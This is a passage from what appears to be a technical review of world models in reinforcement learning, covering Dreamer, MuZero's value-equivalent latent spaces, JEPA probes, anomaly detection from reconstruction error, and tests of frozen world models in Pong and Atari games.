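The agent's results in the real game are further evidence of how accurate the predictions are. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 one-hour games and found a diamond in 0.7%. Training inside the model worked better than imitating the recordings, especially for the hardest items, which would be unlikely if the predicted consequences were mostly wrong.

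Hafner and colleagues also tested how many of the recordings needed to include the player's actions. They measured the accuracy of 16-frame predictions on a scale from 0%, for a model trained with no actions, to 100%, for one trained with all of them. With actions for only 100 hours, the model scored 85% on one measure of image similarity and 100% on another. In another test, the model received actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape. It had evidently learned something general about the controls, because it still scored 76% and 80% in the game's two other dimensions, which it had seen only in video without actions.

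Hafner has since left Google DeepMind to run a robotics company, and other groups have continued this line of work. Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026) describes an open reproduction of Dreamer 4's world model. Its browser demonstration lets a viewer switch, frame by frame, between real Minecraft and the model's version. As of July 2026, the developers had not released the code that trains an agent, so the demonstration has no agent and shows only what the world model has learned from recordings. *Embodied Graph* (2026) introduces a different model for Minecraft and the similar game Crafter. Its prediction error stayed nearly constant as open-loop rollouts got longer, unlike DreamerV3's.

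### Missing details in a decoded frame

The autoencoder that Ha and Schmidhuber trained on Doom reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls in detail, although the bricks have no effect on the game. The one they trained on a car-racing task failed to reproduce the road tiles, which the agent is rewarded for visiting. They used no information about reward in either case, so training did not favour the tiles over the bricks. An object of 2 by 2 pixels covers 0.1% of a 64-by-64 image, so leaving it out barely increases the average error.

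What it means for an object to be missing from a drawn frame depends on the agent. The policies of Dreamer and of Ha and Schmidhuber's agent take the latent state as input, and that state may still contain a saw that the decoder fails to draw. The policies of IRIS and DIAMOND train on the drawn frames, so a saw missing from those frames is also missing from that part of their training. Even a perfectly drawn saw doesn't show that any of these policies responds to it.

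### Abnormal reconstructions as a warning

Poor reconstructions can be useful because they often indicate unfamiliar input. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) explains why this should work for DreamerV3. An autoencoder keeps only as much information as it needs to redraw its training data, so it does badly on images that are very different from that data. The policy has trained on the same data, so it is probably also unprepared for frames that the model redraws badly.

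Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, which appeared in its final form at a computer-vision conference in 2026, use this signal to decide when a driving agent should ignore its camera. For every frame, they compute the average difference between the real pixels and the reconstruction:

$$M(o_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| o_t^{(i)} - \hat o_t^{(i)} \right|$$

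They make this reconstruction with a blank memory, so it depends only on the current frame. An alarm therefore means the image itself looks unfamiliar, and an ordinary-looking car that appears unexpectedly shouldn't set it off. The threshold is five standard deviations above the average error in normal driving. If that average were 0.020 and the standard deviation 0.002, the agent would reject any frame with an error of 0.030 or more.

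After rejecting a frame, the agent continues from the latent state that its world model predicts, as in a rollout. Once a frame passes the test, the agent corrects its latent state to match what the camera shows. This correction matters because the predictions drift further from reality the longer the agent goes without real frames.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, by adding glare, random noise, colour distortion, sudden changes in brightness, or patches that hid part of the view. On a four-lane road, the agent using this method scored higher than the unmodified agent and two alternatives under every kind of disturbance. Disturbing a larger share of the frames hurt every agent's performance more than making each disturbance stronger did.

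For agents with several sensors, they use a measure of surprise, the divergence between the code computed from the observation and the guess made without it:

$$D_{KL}\left[q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\Vert\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

Dreamer reduces this same gap during training. In tests, the gap grew as the researchers added more noise. The agent looks for the combination of sensors with the least surprise and ignores the rest. It coped well with up to five failed sensors, although at least one sensor always remained intact.

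These experiments are good evidence that abnormal reconstructions can identify damaged images, but weaker evidence about real, unfamiliar hazards. A cow on the road might also produce a poor reconstruction if the model has never encountered one, and the agent would then reject the frame and continue with a prediction that contains no cow. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that an agent could respond to an alarm cautiously, for example by pulling over, which would be safer whether the image is damaged or the hazard is real. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) instead combines the detection of unfamiliar situations with automatic retraining of a DreamerV3 agent.

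The signal can also miss mistakes. It averages over the whole image, so a small missing object hardly changes it. A normal reconstruction also doesn't mean that the policy has interpreted the scene correctly. When an agent runs past a moved coin, its world model could still redraw the coin perfectly, in which case the signal would not reveal the mistake.

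## World models that predict no images

The Dreamer agents train their policies without using the decoded frames, so developers could in principle omit them. Some world models have no decoder and learn to predict only rewards, values and good actions, or to predict their own later latent states. It may be impossible to draw the screen from such a model, so researchers plot its latent states, test its numerical forecasts or work backwards from the agent's choices.

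### Situations that share a latent state

Value-equivalent models yield the same updates to a value estimate. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that gives each state a number, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the update as

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\ s' \sim P}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

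where $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state $s'$. The models have to agree for every policy in a chosen set and every function in another.

Suppose a character is one or two steps from a coin that is worth 1 and ends the level, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The backdrop is a desert or a forest, and at each step it has a 20% chance of changing to the other. The table gives the value of always moving right.

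| Steps from the coin | Backdrop | Value | Latent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Desert | 0.9 | A |
| 2 | Forest | 0.9 | A |
| 1 | Desert | 1 | B |
| 1 | Forest | 1 | B |

A model in which "right" leads from A to B, and from B to the coin, predicts every reward and value correctly. A decoder that receives A can't recover which backdrop was on the screen, however large the decoder is. If the two backdrops are equally common and the decoder minimises squared error, it will output a blend of desert and forest.

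The result depends on which functions are in the set. Suppose one function gives 1 to any state with a desert and 0 to any state with a forest. Moving right from two steps away then gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in the desert and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 in the forest, and a model with one latent state for both can't produce both values. Grimm and colleagues proved that fewer models qualify as one adds policies and functions, until only a perfect model is left. With 10 states, 2 actions and known rewards, two suitably different policies and ten independent functions are enough to rule out every other model.

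A year later, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues relaxed the definition in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021). A model now qualifies if it gives the correct value function for each policy in the set, so arbitrary functions like the desert one no longer matter. The two-state model qualifies for all policies that ignore the backdrop. It would give wrong values for a policy that moves right only in the desert, but the best policy need not depend on the backdrop. More generally, they proved that if a model gives correct values for every deterministic policy, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment.

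A value-equivalent model can discard the scenery but doesn't have to, so a decoder may still be able to draw the scenery from it.

### MuZero's training and its latent space

MuZero plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level using a learned model in place of the rules. An encoder $h$ turns the current observation into a latent state, a dynamics network $g$ predicts the next latent state and the reward, and a third network $f$ outputs action probabilities and a value:

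$$z^0 = h(o_t), \qquad (z^{k+1}, u^k) = g(z^k, a_{t+k}), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(z^k)$$

Before each move, MuZero runs a tree search, which uses these networks to try out many sequences of actions. For training, it takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes only the first observation and runs the model along the recorded actions for $K$ steps. Leaving out minor details, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[\ell_r(r_{t+k}, u^k) + \ell_v(G_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell_p(\pi^{\text{search}}_{t+k}, p^k)\right]$$

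The first term compares predicted and real rewards. In the second, the target $G$ is the sum of the next few real rewards plus the search's estimate of later rewards. The third compares the action probabilities with how often the search tried each action. No term involves the later observations. Grimm and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, reducing a loss of this kind also lowers an upper bound on how far the model departs from proper value equivalence.

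In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) plotted the latent states that this training produces in MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill. Each latent state had four numbers, which they reduced to three with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which the data vary most. They plotted the latent state for every combination of the car's position and velocity as a point in three dimensions, coloured by the state's estimated value.

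At the start of training, the points were bunched together. By the end, they formed a curved sheet in which most of the original grid of positions and velocities was still visible. This is partly to be expected, because the encoder received the position and velocity directly. The arrangement of the colours, which show the states' values, is more interesting. States with high and low values often lie side by side in the original grid, even though the car needs a long series of moves to get from one to the other, but they were far apart on the sheet.

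De Vries and colleagues concluded that MuZero places states close together if the car can easily get from one to the other. But they note that such states also have similar values in MountainCar, which has one starting area and one goal. The picture therefore can't show whether the network has arranged the states by travel time or by value. Part of the sheet's shape also comes from the design of the network, which rescales every latent state so that its smallest number is 0 and its largest is 1.

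Another plot showed a single successful drive as two lines. One joined the latent states that the encoder computed from each real observation. The other started from the first of these states and continued with the dynamics network alone. Both lines should describe the same drive, but the second went off into a completely different region. This happened repeatedly in other runs, and nothing in the loss prevents it. The forecasts may still have been accurate, since two distant latent states can produce the same rewards and values. But a decoder or probe trained on encoded observations may give meaningless outputs when applied to MuZero's predicted states.

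The researchers then added a penalty for the distance between the two lines. The penalty kept the lines close together and made the agent learn MountainCar faster, but it didn't help in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In another test, the MountainCar agents saw real observations only at intervals and relied on their models in between. All of them still solved the task with one observation every 10 steps, though they had trained on rollouts of only 3 steps. One agent with the penalty solved it with gaps of 200 steps, the maximum length of an episode. These results come from one run of each agent.

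### MuZero's errors on unfamiliar actions

A value-equivalent model should predict the rewards for any policy in its set, including policies that the agent has never followed. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested this with 30 agents each for CartPole and Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and 20 for Breakout. For a given list of actions, they compared the discounted rewards the model predicted with those in the real game:

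$$\text{error} = \left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k u^k\right|$$

When the actions came from the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero for short sequences. It grew steadily as the sequences approached the length used in training, which was 10 steps in CartPole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. So MuZero's model was not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that had produced its data.

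Next, the researchers tested the model on every possible sequence of 8 actions in CartPole and 4 in the other games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. They also used models saved at one point in training to evaluate policies from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, early models were particularly bad at evaluating the better policies learned later, so searching longer in an early model would not have helped the agent find them. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because 5 steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ.

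To find out how much these errors matter for planning, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search, so that the search depended on the model's predicted rewards. They ran the search with and without the policy network's suggestions about which actions to try. Without suggestions, planning in the learned model worked somewhat in CartPole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With suggestions, it did better than the policy network alone in CartPole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was much smaller than from planning in the real game, and there was no gain in Breakout. In CartPole, they confirmed that the suggestions kept the search on sequences for which the model was more accurate.

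A display of MuZero's predicted rewards is therefore most trustworthy for moves the agent is likely to make. It is least trustworthy for showing what would have happened if the agent had done something unusual, which may be what a viewer most wants to know. This is compatible with Chung and colleagues' finding that MuZero's plans are a good guide to its next five actions, because a viewer can predict an agent's actions from its plan even if the model is wrong about the alternatives.

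### Forecasts learned from missing observations

MuZero's developers chose rewards, values and action probabilities as the things to predict. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, trained a model with no prediction target at all. At each step, their agent sees the real observation with probability $p$, and otherwise the output of a network $M$:

$$x_t = \begin{cases} o_t & \text{with probability } p \\ M(x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

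The policy receives $x_t$ with no indication of whether it is real. Training adjusts the policy and $M$ together to earn more reward in the real game, and does not measure whether the output of $M$ resembles the missing observation. If $M$ learns to forecast, it does so because forecasts help the agent earn reward.

In one task, the agent had to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. It still succeeded when it saw only 10% of the observations, and about half the time when it saw 5%. Because $M$ outputs the same kind of numbers as the environment, the researchers could draw its predictions as a cart and pole. They could also train a new policy entirely inside $M$. In one version of $M$, the pole came to rest at a slant. The policy trained there could swing up the pole in the original environment, but balanced it only briefly.

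Freeman and colleagues explain this by what the agent needed from $M$. Occasional glimpses of the real pole are enough to keep it balanced, but swinging it up requires better forecasts, so $M$ learned mainly about the swing. When the agent saw most of the observations, it didn't need $M$, so $M$ learned little. They also point out that, for the easier task of balancing a pole that is already upright, a controller that works in a model with random coefficients often works on the real pole too. An agent's success is therefore poor evidence that its model is accurate.

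In a grid world with apples to collect and fires to avoid, the learned model was even more selective. When the agent moves right, everything in its view should shift one square to the left. The researchers compared predicted and real views over 1,000 random moves in each direction. A typical model with a convolutional network had learned the correct shift only for moves down and moves to the right, which was enough for the task. Models with a fully connected network, which has no built-in tendency to treat all squares alike, produced predictions that nobody could interpret. Policies using these models still did almost as well, so in that case $M$ probably gave the policy useful signals without forecasting the view.

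For a car-racing game, the researchers compressed the screen with an autoencoder, as Ha and Schmidhuber had done, and $M$ predicted the codes. The decoder could draw what the policy received in place of the hidden frames. With only 10% of frames visible, the drawings showed the car drifting relative to the road and bends coming up. In one stretch without real frames, the drawings included a nonexistent bend, which vanished at the next real observation. $M$ also tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a bend was in view. The agent could still drive well with 70% of the frames hidden.

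### Models that predict their own embeddings

Another kind of model learns by predicting the latent states of future frames. An encoder turns each frame into an embedding $z_t$, a latent state for that frame, and a predictor estimates the embedding several steps ahead from the history and the actions. Researchers call this a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The loss in the version studied by Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, includes

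$$\sum_{\Delta \in \{1,4,16\}} w_\Delta \lVert \hat z_{t+\Delta} - z_{t+\Delta} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, R(z)$$

Without the second term, $R$, the encoder could make the prediction error zero by giving every frame the same embedding. $R$ prevents this by keeping the embeddings spread out in a bell curve.

The encoder can drop anything that doesn't help predict later embeddings. To find out what it keeps, Tan and colleagues built a simulator in which a robot finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and stiffness vary between episodes without affecting its appearance. They trained models that differed in their inputs and in what they had to predict besides embeddings, then applied linear probes. The table shows the probes' $R^2$ while the finger was touching the object.

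| Model receives | Model also predicts | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | – | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Camera, finger position, touch | – | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Camera | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Camera, finger position, touch | Finger position, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Network trained directly on the true answers | – | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

A model that had to predict touch from the camera contained readable information about the object's stiffness, but a model that received touch without having to predict it did not. Stiffness hardly affects how the object moves, so it helps little in predicting image embeddings, but it strongly affects the peak force on the finger. Small neural networks used as probes recovered no more information than linear probes.

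Recordings from real robots gave a similar result. A probe could read the current force from an untrained network that received the force as input, with an $R^2$ of 0.91. Training to predict embeddings alone lowered the $R^2$ to −0.16, but a model also trained to predict pose and force scored 0.88. Training can therefore make information harder to read than it was in an untrained network.

Predicting further ahead also mattered, as it did for the maps that Gregor and colleagues decoded. In one comparison of camera-only models, adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised the $R^2$ for the object's velocity from 0.30 to 0.64. Velocity barely changes the next frame but greatly affects where the object is 16 steps later.

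Tan and colleagues then tested whether the forecasts depended on the same quantities. They calculated how much a forecast changes with a quantity such as drag, and divided this by how much the real outcome changes. A ratio of 1 means that drag affects the forecast as much as it affects the real outcome, and 0 means that it has no effect on the forecast. For an object gliding freely, the last model in the table had a ratio of 1.04, although drag was hard to read from its latent state. The network may have used the object's recent slowing without storing drag in a form that a linear probe can extract.

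The opposite also happened when the researchers gave another model extra training targets that made the hidden quantities easier to read. A probe could then read drag from glides almost perfectly, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further. For mass, the probe's $R^2$ at the start of a push rose from 0.10 to 0.48, but the forecast of the push's effect had a ratio of only 0.23 and was no more accurate than before. Displaying these probe readings beside the forecasts would mislead viewers about how the forecasts arose.

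The researchers froze this model and trained new output networks on its latent state. One trained to predict future embeddings had an error of 0.34 for the effect of a push, and giving it the true mass, drag and stiffness reduced this only to 0.33. Another, trained to predict the difference between pushing and not pushing, reached 0.19 without those values, so missing information was not the main problem. These models of a two-dimensional world are small, with about five million parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

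### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

All these methods need access to a network's latent states or predictions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, instead prove that, for a sufficiently capable agent, one can work out a model of the environment from its choices alone. Their theorem assumes that:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other.
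- The agent observes the full state, accepts a goal as an input, and always chooses the same action for the same history and goal.
- A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

The recovery procedure has the agent bet on an outcome. Suppose a character tries to jump onto a ledge, and each jump succeeds with an unknown probability $P$. The researcher gives the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press "jump" now and then land on the ledge in at most $k$ of its next 10 attempts from the same spot, or press "duck" now and then land on it in more than $k$ of them. Its first action shows which result it is pursuing.

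If $P$ is 0.7, the chance of at most 6 successes is 35%, so a perfect agent ducks when $k = 6$. The chance of at most 7 is 62%, so it jumps when $k = 7$. The choice switches at $k = 7$, so the researcher estimates $P$ as $(7 - 0.5)/10 = 0.65$. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a complete model of the environment.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but the limit on its failures also limits the error:

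$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Ten attempts require a goal of 21 sub-goals, because each attempt takes two and the first action adds one. For $P = 0.7$ and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.14 with ten attempts. With 100 attempts it is at most 0.05, or 0.06 if the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate. Rare events are harder to recover. If an event has a probability of 0.01, the maximum error with 100 attempts is also about 0.01, so even a perfect agent at this goal depth need not have learned that the event can happen.

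The theorem holds only for goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that one can infer nothing about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is perfect only at goals for the next step. For example, if all actions have the same effect, every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities are.

An experiment tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell from 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and asked about short goals to 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000 steps and asked about long ones. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. However, these agents had learned an explicit model and planned with it. The procedure recovered that model without access to the agents' internals, but the experiment gives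 no evidence that agents trained without a world model acquire one.

The theorem has little bearing on most of the agents whose displays researchers have studied. A CoinRun agent doesn't accept goals as inputs, so nobody can test what it predicts about its jumps by giving it different goals, and many other agents see only part of their environment. Richens and colleagues also stress that they prove a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem but contain no latent state to decode.

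The range of goals matters in the same way as the set of functions in value equivalence. An agent that can reach a desert or a forest on request must encode how the backdrop changes, but an agent that only collects coins need not. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses the related problem that real agents are good at some goals and bad at others. It replaces the single guarantee for all goals with a separate guarantee for each transition, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. An agent might then provide an accurate estimate of how often it lands a particular jump, but not of what happens when it touches a saw.

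## Checking a world model's predictions against the environment

MuZero plays at a superhuman level with a model that is often wrong about unusual actions, so an agent's score is poor evidence that its world model is accurate. Researchers can test the model on its own by freezing it, so it stops learning, and comparing its predictions with the real game. They can also train a new policy entirely inside the frozen model and see how well it plays the real game.

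### An outside player in frozen models of Pong

Lu and colleagues used frozen models of Pong from five agents: DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM. They first reproduced each agent from 100,000 steps of real play. TWISTER and STORM predict latent states with a transformer, and Simulus predicts image tokens, as IRIS does. The first side to score 21 points wins a game of Pong, so an agent's result lies between −21 and 21.

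The rollouts looked consistent when each agent's own policy played inside its world model. The researchers then used a different policy, which had learned from real Pong and chose its actions from the predicted frames. All five models made visible errors over rollouts of 512 steps. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's rollout, and the player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND's. In TWISTER's, the ball hit the paddle but didn't bounce correctly, and in Simulus's, it reversed direction for no reason. STORM's model didn't respond properly to the policy's actions.

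These are selected examples, and the same kinds of error occurred in several models. The researchers did not count the errors, so we can't tell from the rollouts which model is the most accurate.

A video of an agent playing inside its own world model is a lenient test of that model. The agent's policy and world model learn together, so the policy tends to reach situations the model has trained on. An outside player reaches other situations and is a more demanding test.

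### Policies trained from scratch

Lu and colleagues also trained a new policy inside each frozen model, using the agent's usual learning method but no play in the real environment. The table shows average results over 20 real games.

| World model | Original agent | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
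| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

STORM's new policy scored no points. DreamerV3's result is the least striking, because the original agent was already losing on average. Each agent comes from a single training run, so a repeat could change any of these numbers. But four of the five results fell by more than 29 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

The researchers extended the comparison to the 26 games in the standard Atari 100K benchmark. They left out DIAMOND, which would have needed about 17 days of computation per game. The new policy scored lower than the original agent in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM.

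These counts include some very small differences. Simulus's new policy scored 30.8 in Freeway, against 31.6 for the original agent, but 0 in Kangaroo, against 8,220. STORM's new policies scored 0 in half the games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns over 10,000 points. These policies had probably settled on useless actions. If a model's predictions barely change with the action, a policy can't learn from them which actions are better.

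### Freezing the model during training

Lu and colleagues suggest that these agents succeed because they keep playing the real game and use the new recordings to correct their world models. Each model then needs to be accurate only for situations close to those the current policy produces.

To test this, they froze each model at 50%, 75% or 100% of its usual training time and kept training the policy until 150%. The table gives the final results in real Pong.

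| Model frozen at | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| 50% | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |
| 75% | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| 100% | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

The results only partly support the explanation. Freezing the model hurt DreamerV3 badly, and DIAMOND and TWISTER less, but it helped Simulus. The researchers expected earlier freezing to do more harm, but for DIAMOND it did less.

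DIAMOND's results also suggest that a policy's prior experience affects how well it performs after training in a frozen model. An experienced policy still scored 11.4 after further training in a model frozen at 100%, whereas a policy trained from scratch in a frozen model scored −9.6. An inexperienced policy makes mistakes that an experienced one doesn't, and the model may predict their consequences poorly.

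Training inside a frozen model can work if the model is accurate enough. *Neural Motion Simulator* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents MoSim, a model that predicts a robot's joint positions and velocities. Its design includes the general form of the equations for rigid bodies. On three simulated control tasks, policies trained only in MoSim scored nearly as well as policies trained in the real simulator. A harder task, making a two-legged "cheetah" run, caused difficulties. MoSim's prediction problem was easier than that of the Pong models because its inputs were physical quantities rather than images.

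Hao and colleagues measured how much a model's accuracy depends on its training data. They gave two versions of DreamerV3 five real steps of the cheetah moving at random and compared their predictions for the next 16. The version trained on random movements had a squared error of 0.19, while the version trained on recordings from DreamerV3's own learning had an error of 6.53. On recordings of a skilled agent, the first version had the larger error (11.13 against 4.89), although at 100 steps it was again more accurate. An accuracy figure for a world model is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the behaviour in the test.

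### The cost of leaving out the ball

A world model can draw Pong without a ball and still have a very low average error. Suppose the ball covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64-by-64 frame. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the ball is 0.6 brighter than the background. If the model leaves out the ball and draws everything else perfectly, the average squared error is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.6^2}{4096} \approx 0.00035$$

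Drawing the ball correctly but making every pixel 0.02 too dark gives an error of $0.02^2 = 0.0004$, which is slightly worse than the error from leaving out the ball. Most viewers wouldn't notice the darker frame, but a frame without the ball is useless for playing Pong.

Drawing the ball in the wrong place doubles the error of leaving it out, to 0.0007, because 4 pixels are wrong where the ball should be and 4 more are wrong where the model drew it. If the model is less than 50% sure of the ball's position, leaving the ball out gives a lower expected error than drawing it in the likeliest place. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is a faint ball in each possible place, for the same reason that an unpredictable boxer comes out blurred.

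*Drama* (2024) describes a world model whose smallest version often omitted the ball from its predicted frames of Breakout. The agent using this version played the game poorly. A larger version drew the ball in most frames, and its agent played much better. The small version didn't have this problem in Pong, perhaps because Pong has no coloured bricks to take up part of the model's limited capacity.

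The same problem can affect larger objects in more detailed games. In *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) found that STORM reproduced the scenery of the action game Hollow Knight but missed the player's character and the enemy. They gave the model additional input from a separate network that can track an object once a person has marked it in a few frames. The average score rose from 148% to 186% of a human's on Atari games where this network could detect all the relevant objects, but only from 81% to 83% on the other games.

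The Pong rollouts contradict another claim by Zhang and colleagues, that DreamerV3 and STORM capture the dynamics of Atari games "almost perfectly" because the graphics are so simple. Simple graphics make it easy to predict most of the pixels correctly, but a model can do that and still get the ball wrong, because the ball covers only a few pixels.

### Extra weight on the ball

Lu and colleagues tried to correct the models by adding a second loss that covers only the ball:

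$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ball}} = \frac{\sum_p m_p\,(o_p - \hat o_p)^2}{\max\left(1,\ \sum_p m_p\right)}$$

The mask $m_p$ is 1 for pixels on the real ball and 0 elsewhere. Dividing by the number of ball pixels makes the loss independent of the ball's size, and the maximum prevents division by zero when there is no ball. In the example above, a missing ball gives $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ball}} = 0.36$. With a weight of 0.1, it adds 0.036 to the total loss, about 100 times as much as the ball contributed before. The new loss doesn't penalise a second ball drawn elsewhere, because the mask covers only the real one.

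The researchers used the same recordings of real Pong to train each world model with and without the extra loss. They then trained identical new policies whose only input was the frames the models generated. The table gives the policies' average results in the real game over three versions of each model, with standard deviations.

| World model | Without ball loss | With ball loss |
|---|---|---|
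| DreamerV3 | −19.2 ± 3.2 | −13.4 ± 1.7 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 ± 4.5 | −1.0 ± 4.2 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 ± 0.9 | −8.3 ± 10.5 |
| Simulus | −16.8 ± 3.8 | −5.1 ± 5.7 |
| STORM | −21.0 ± 0.0 | −21.0 ± 0.0 |

Four of the models improved, and the ball also behaved better in the rollouts of DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER. This is good evidence that neglect of the ball was part of the problem. STORM didn't improve, which makes sense because its main fault was responding poorly to actions. In Simulus, the loss trained only the part that compresses and redraws images, and the model's rollouts didn't clearly improve.

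The table probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers tried three weights for each model and kept the one that scored best in this same test. The wrong weight could lower the score, as when DIAMOND fell to −20.8 with a weight of 1. All the policies remained far from a perfect 21. Someone has to identify the important object in advance, and the method can't be applied directly to a game rule that has no location on the screen.

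### Two conditions for a faithful model

Drawn frames can't be used to test a world model that has no decoder. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, propose a test that works on latent states. Let $s_t$ be the true state of the environment, $z_t$ the latent state that the model computes from real observations, and $g$ the network that predicts the next latent state. They call a model faithful if, after a few initial observations, it meets two conditions:

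$$g(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_t = z'_{t'} \;\Rightarrow\; s_t = s'_{t'}$$

Under the first condition, if a pole is falling to the left, predicting its next position should give the same latent state as watching it fall and encoding the new observation. The second condition requires that two different states of the environment never share a latent state, which rules out a model that gives every observation the same latent state.

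A model that fails the test may not represent everything in the environment, but it can still be good for its task. A value-equivalent model, for example, may fail the second condition by design.

To measure the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider start from one encoded observation and apply $g$ repeatedly along a recorded list of actions. After $H$ steps, they compare the predicted latent state $\hat z_H$ with the one encoded from the real observations:

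$$\text{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H)$$

Latent rollout consistency (LRC) is the same $R^2$ measure used for probes, calculated here across 1,000 recorded episodes. Suppose the latent state is a single number, and its encoded values after 30 steps in four episodes are 1, 3, 5 and 7. If the model predicts 2, 3, 5 and 6, its total squared error is 2. Predicting the average, 4, every time gives a total squared error of 20, so the LRC is $1 - 2/20 = 90\%$.

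### High rewards with inaccurate forecasts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3 and two models without image decoders, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. TD-MPC2 learns to predict its own latent states, rewards and values. LeWM is a joint-embedding model that learns without rewards and has no policy, so a planner has to choose its actions. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum, swing up a pole on a moving cart, and bring the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target. The researchers trained some versions on images and others on exact positions and velocities.

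DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards from images despite a low LRC. In the cart task, TD-MPC2's LRC after 10 steps was 30% with images, compared with 97% with exact values. All three models' predictions from images diverged from the real movement within 30 steps, less than a second of simulated time.

The test recordings came from random actions, which might put a model trained on skilled play at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the test on recordings of each model's own controller. LRC was equal or lower on these recordings in every case except LeWM with images in the arm task. Comparing decoded predictions with the true physical states led to the same main conclusions, so these conclusions don't depend on how each model arranges its latent states.

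The abstract states that none of these models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. This fits the results from images but is too strong for exact inputs. Given exact inputs, LeWM had an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps in the cart task and scored 757 out of about 1,000 with a planner that depended on its forecasts.

Images are difficult partly because a single frame shows where a pole is but not how fast it is moving. Probes recovered velocities less accurately than positions. When the researchers added the true velocities to the encoder's input in the cart task, TD-MPC2's LRC after 10 steps rose from 30% to 81%, but its reward hardly changed. LeWM's LRC rose from 96.7% to 99.6%, but its score rose only from 151 to 178. Swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps, so accurate short forecasts aren't enough. DreamerV3 got worse, perhaps because it had the velocity when encoding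 an observation but not when predicting the next latent state.

Missing velocities don't explain every failure, because a model can receive all the information it needs and still fail to learn how its latent states should change. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the exact positions and velocities with a fixed formula that loses no information. LeWM still solved the cart task after one layer of scrambling but failed after two.

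### Accurate probes with inaccurate dynamics

A probe reads a latent state that the model computes from a real observation, without using the network that predicts the next state. The probe might correctly read a pole's angle as 10 degrees even if the model then predicts that the pole will jump to 40 degrees.

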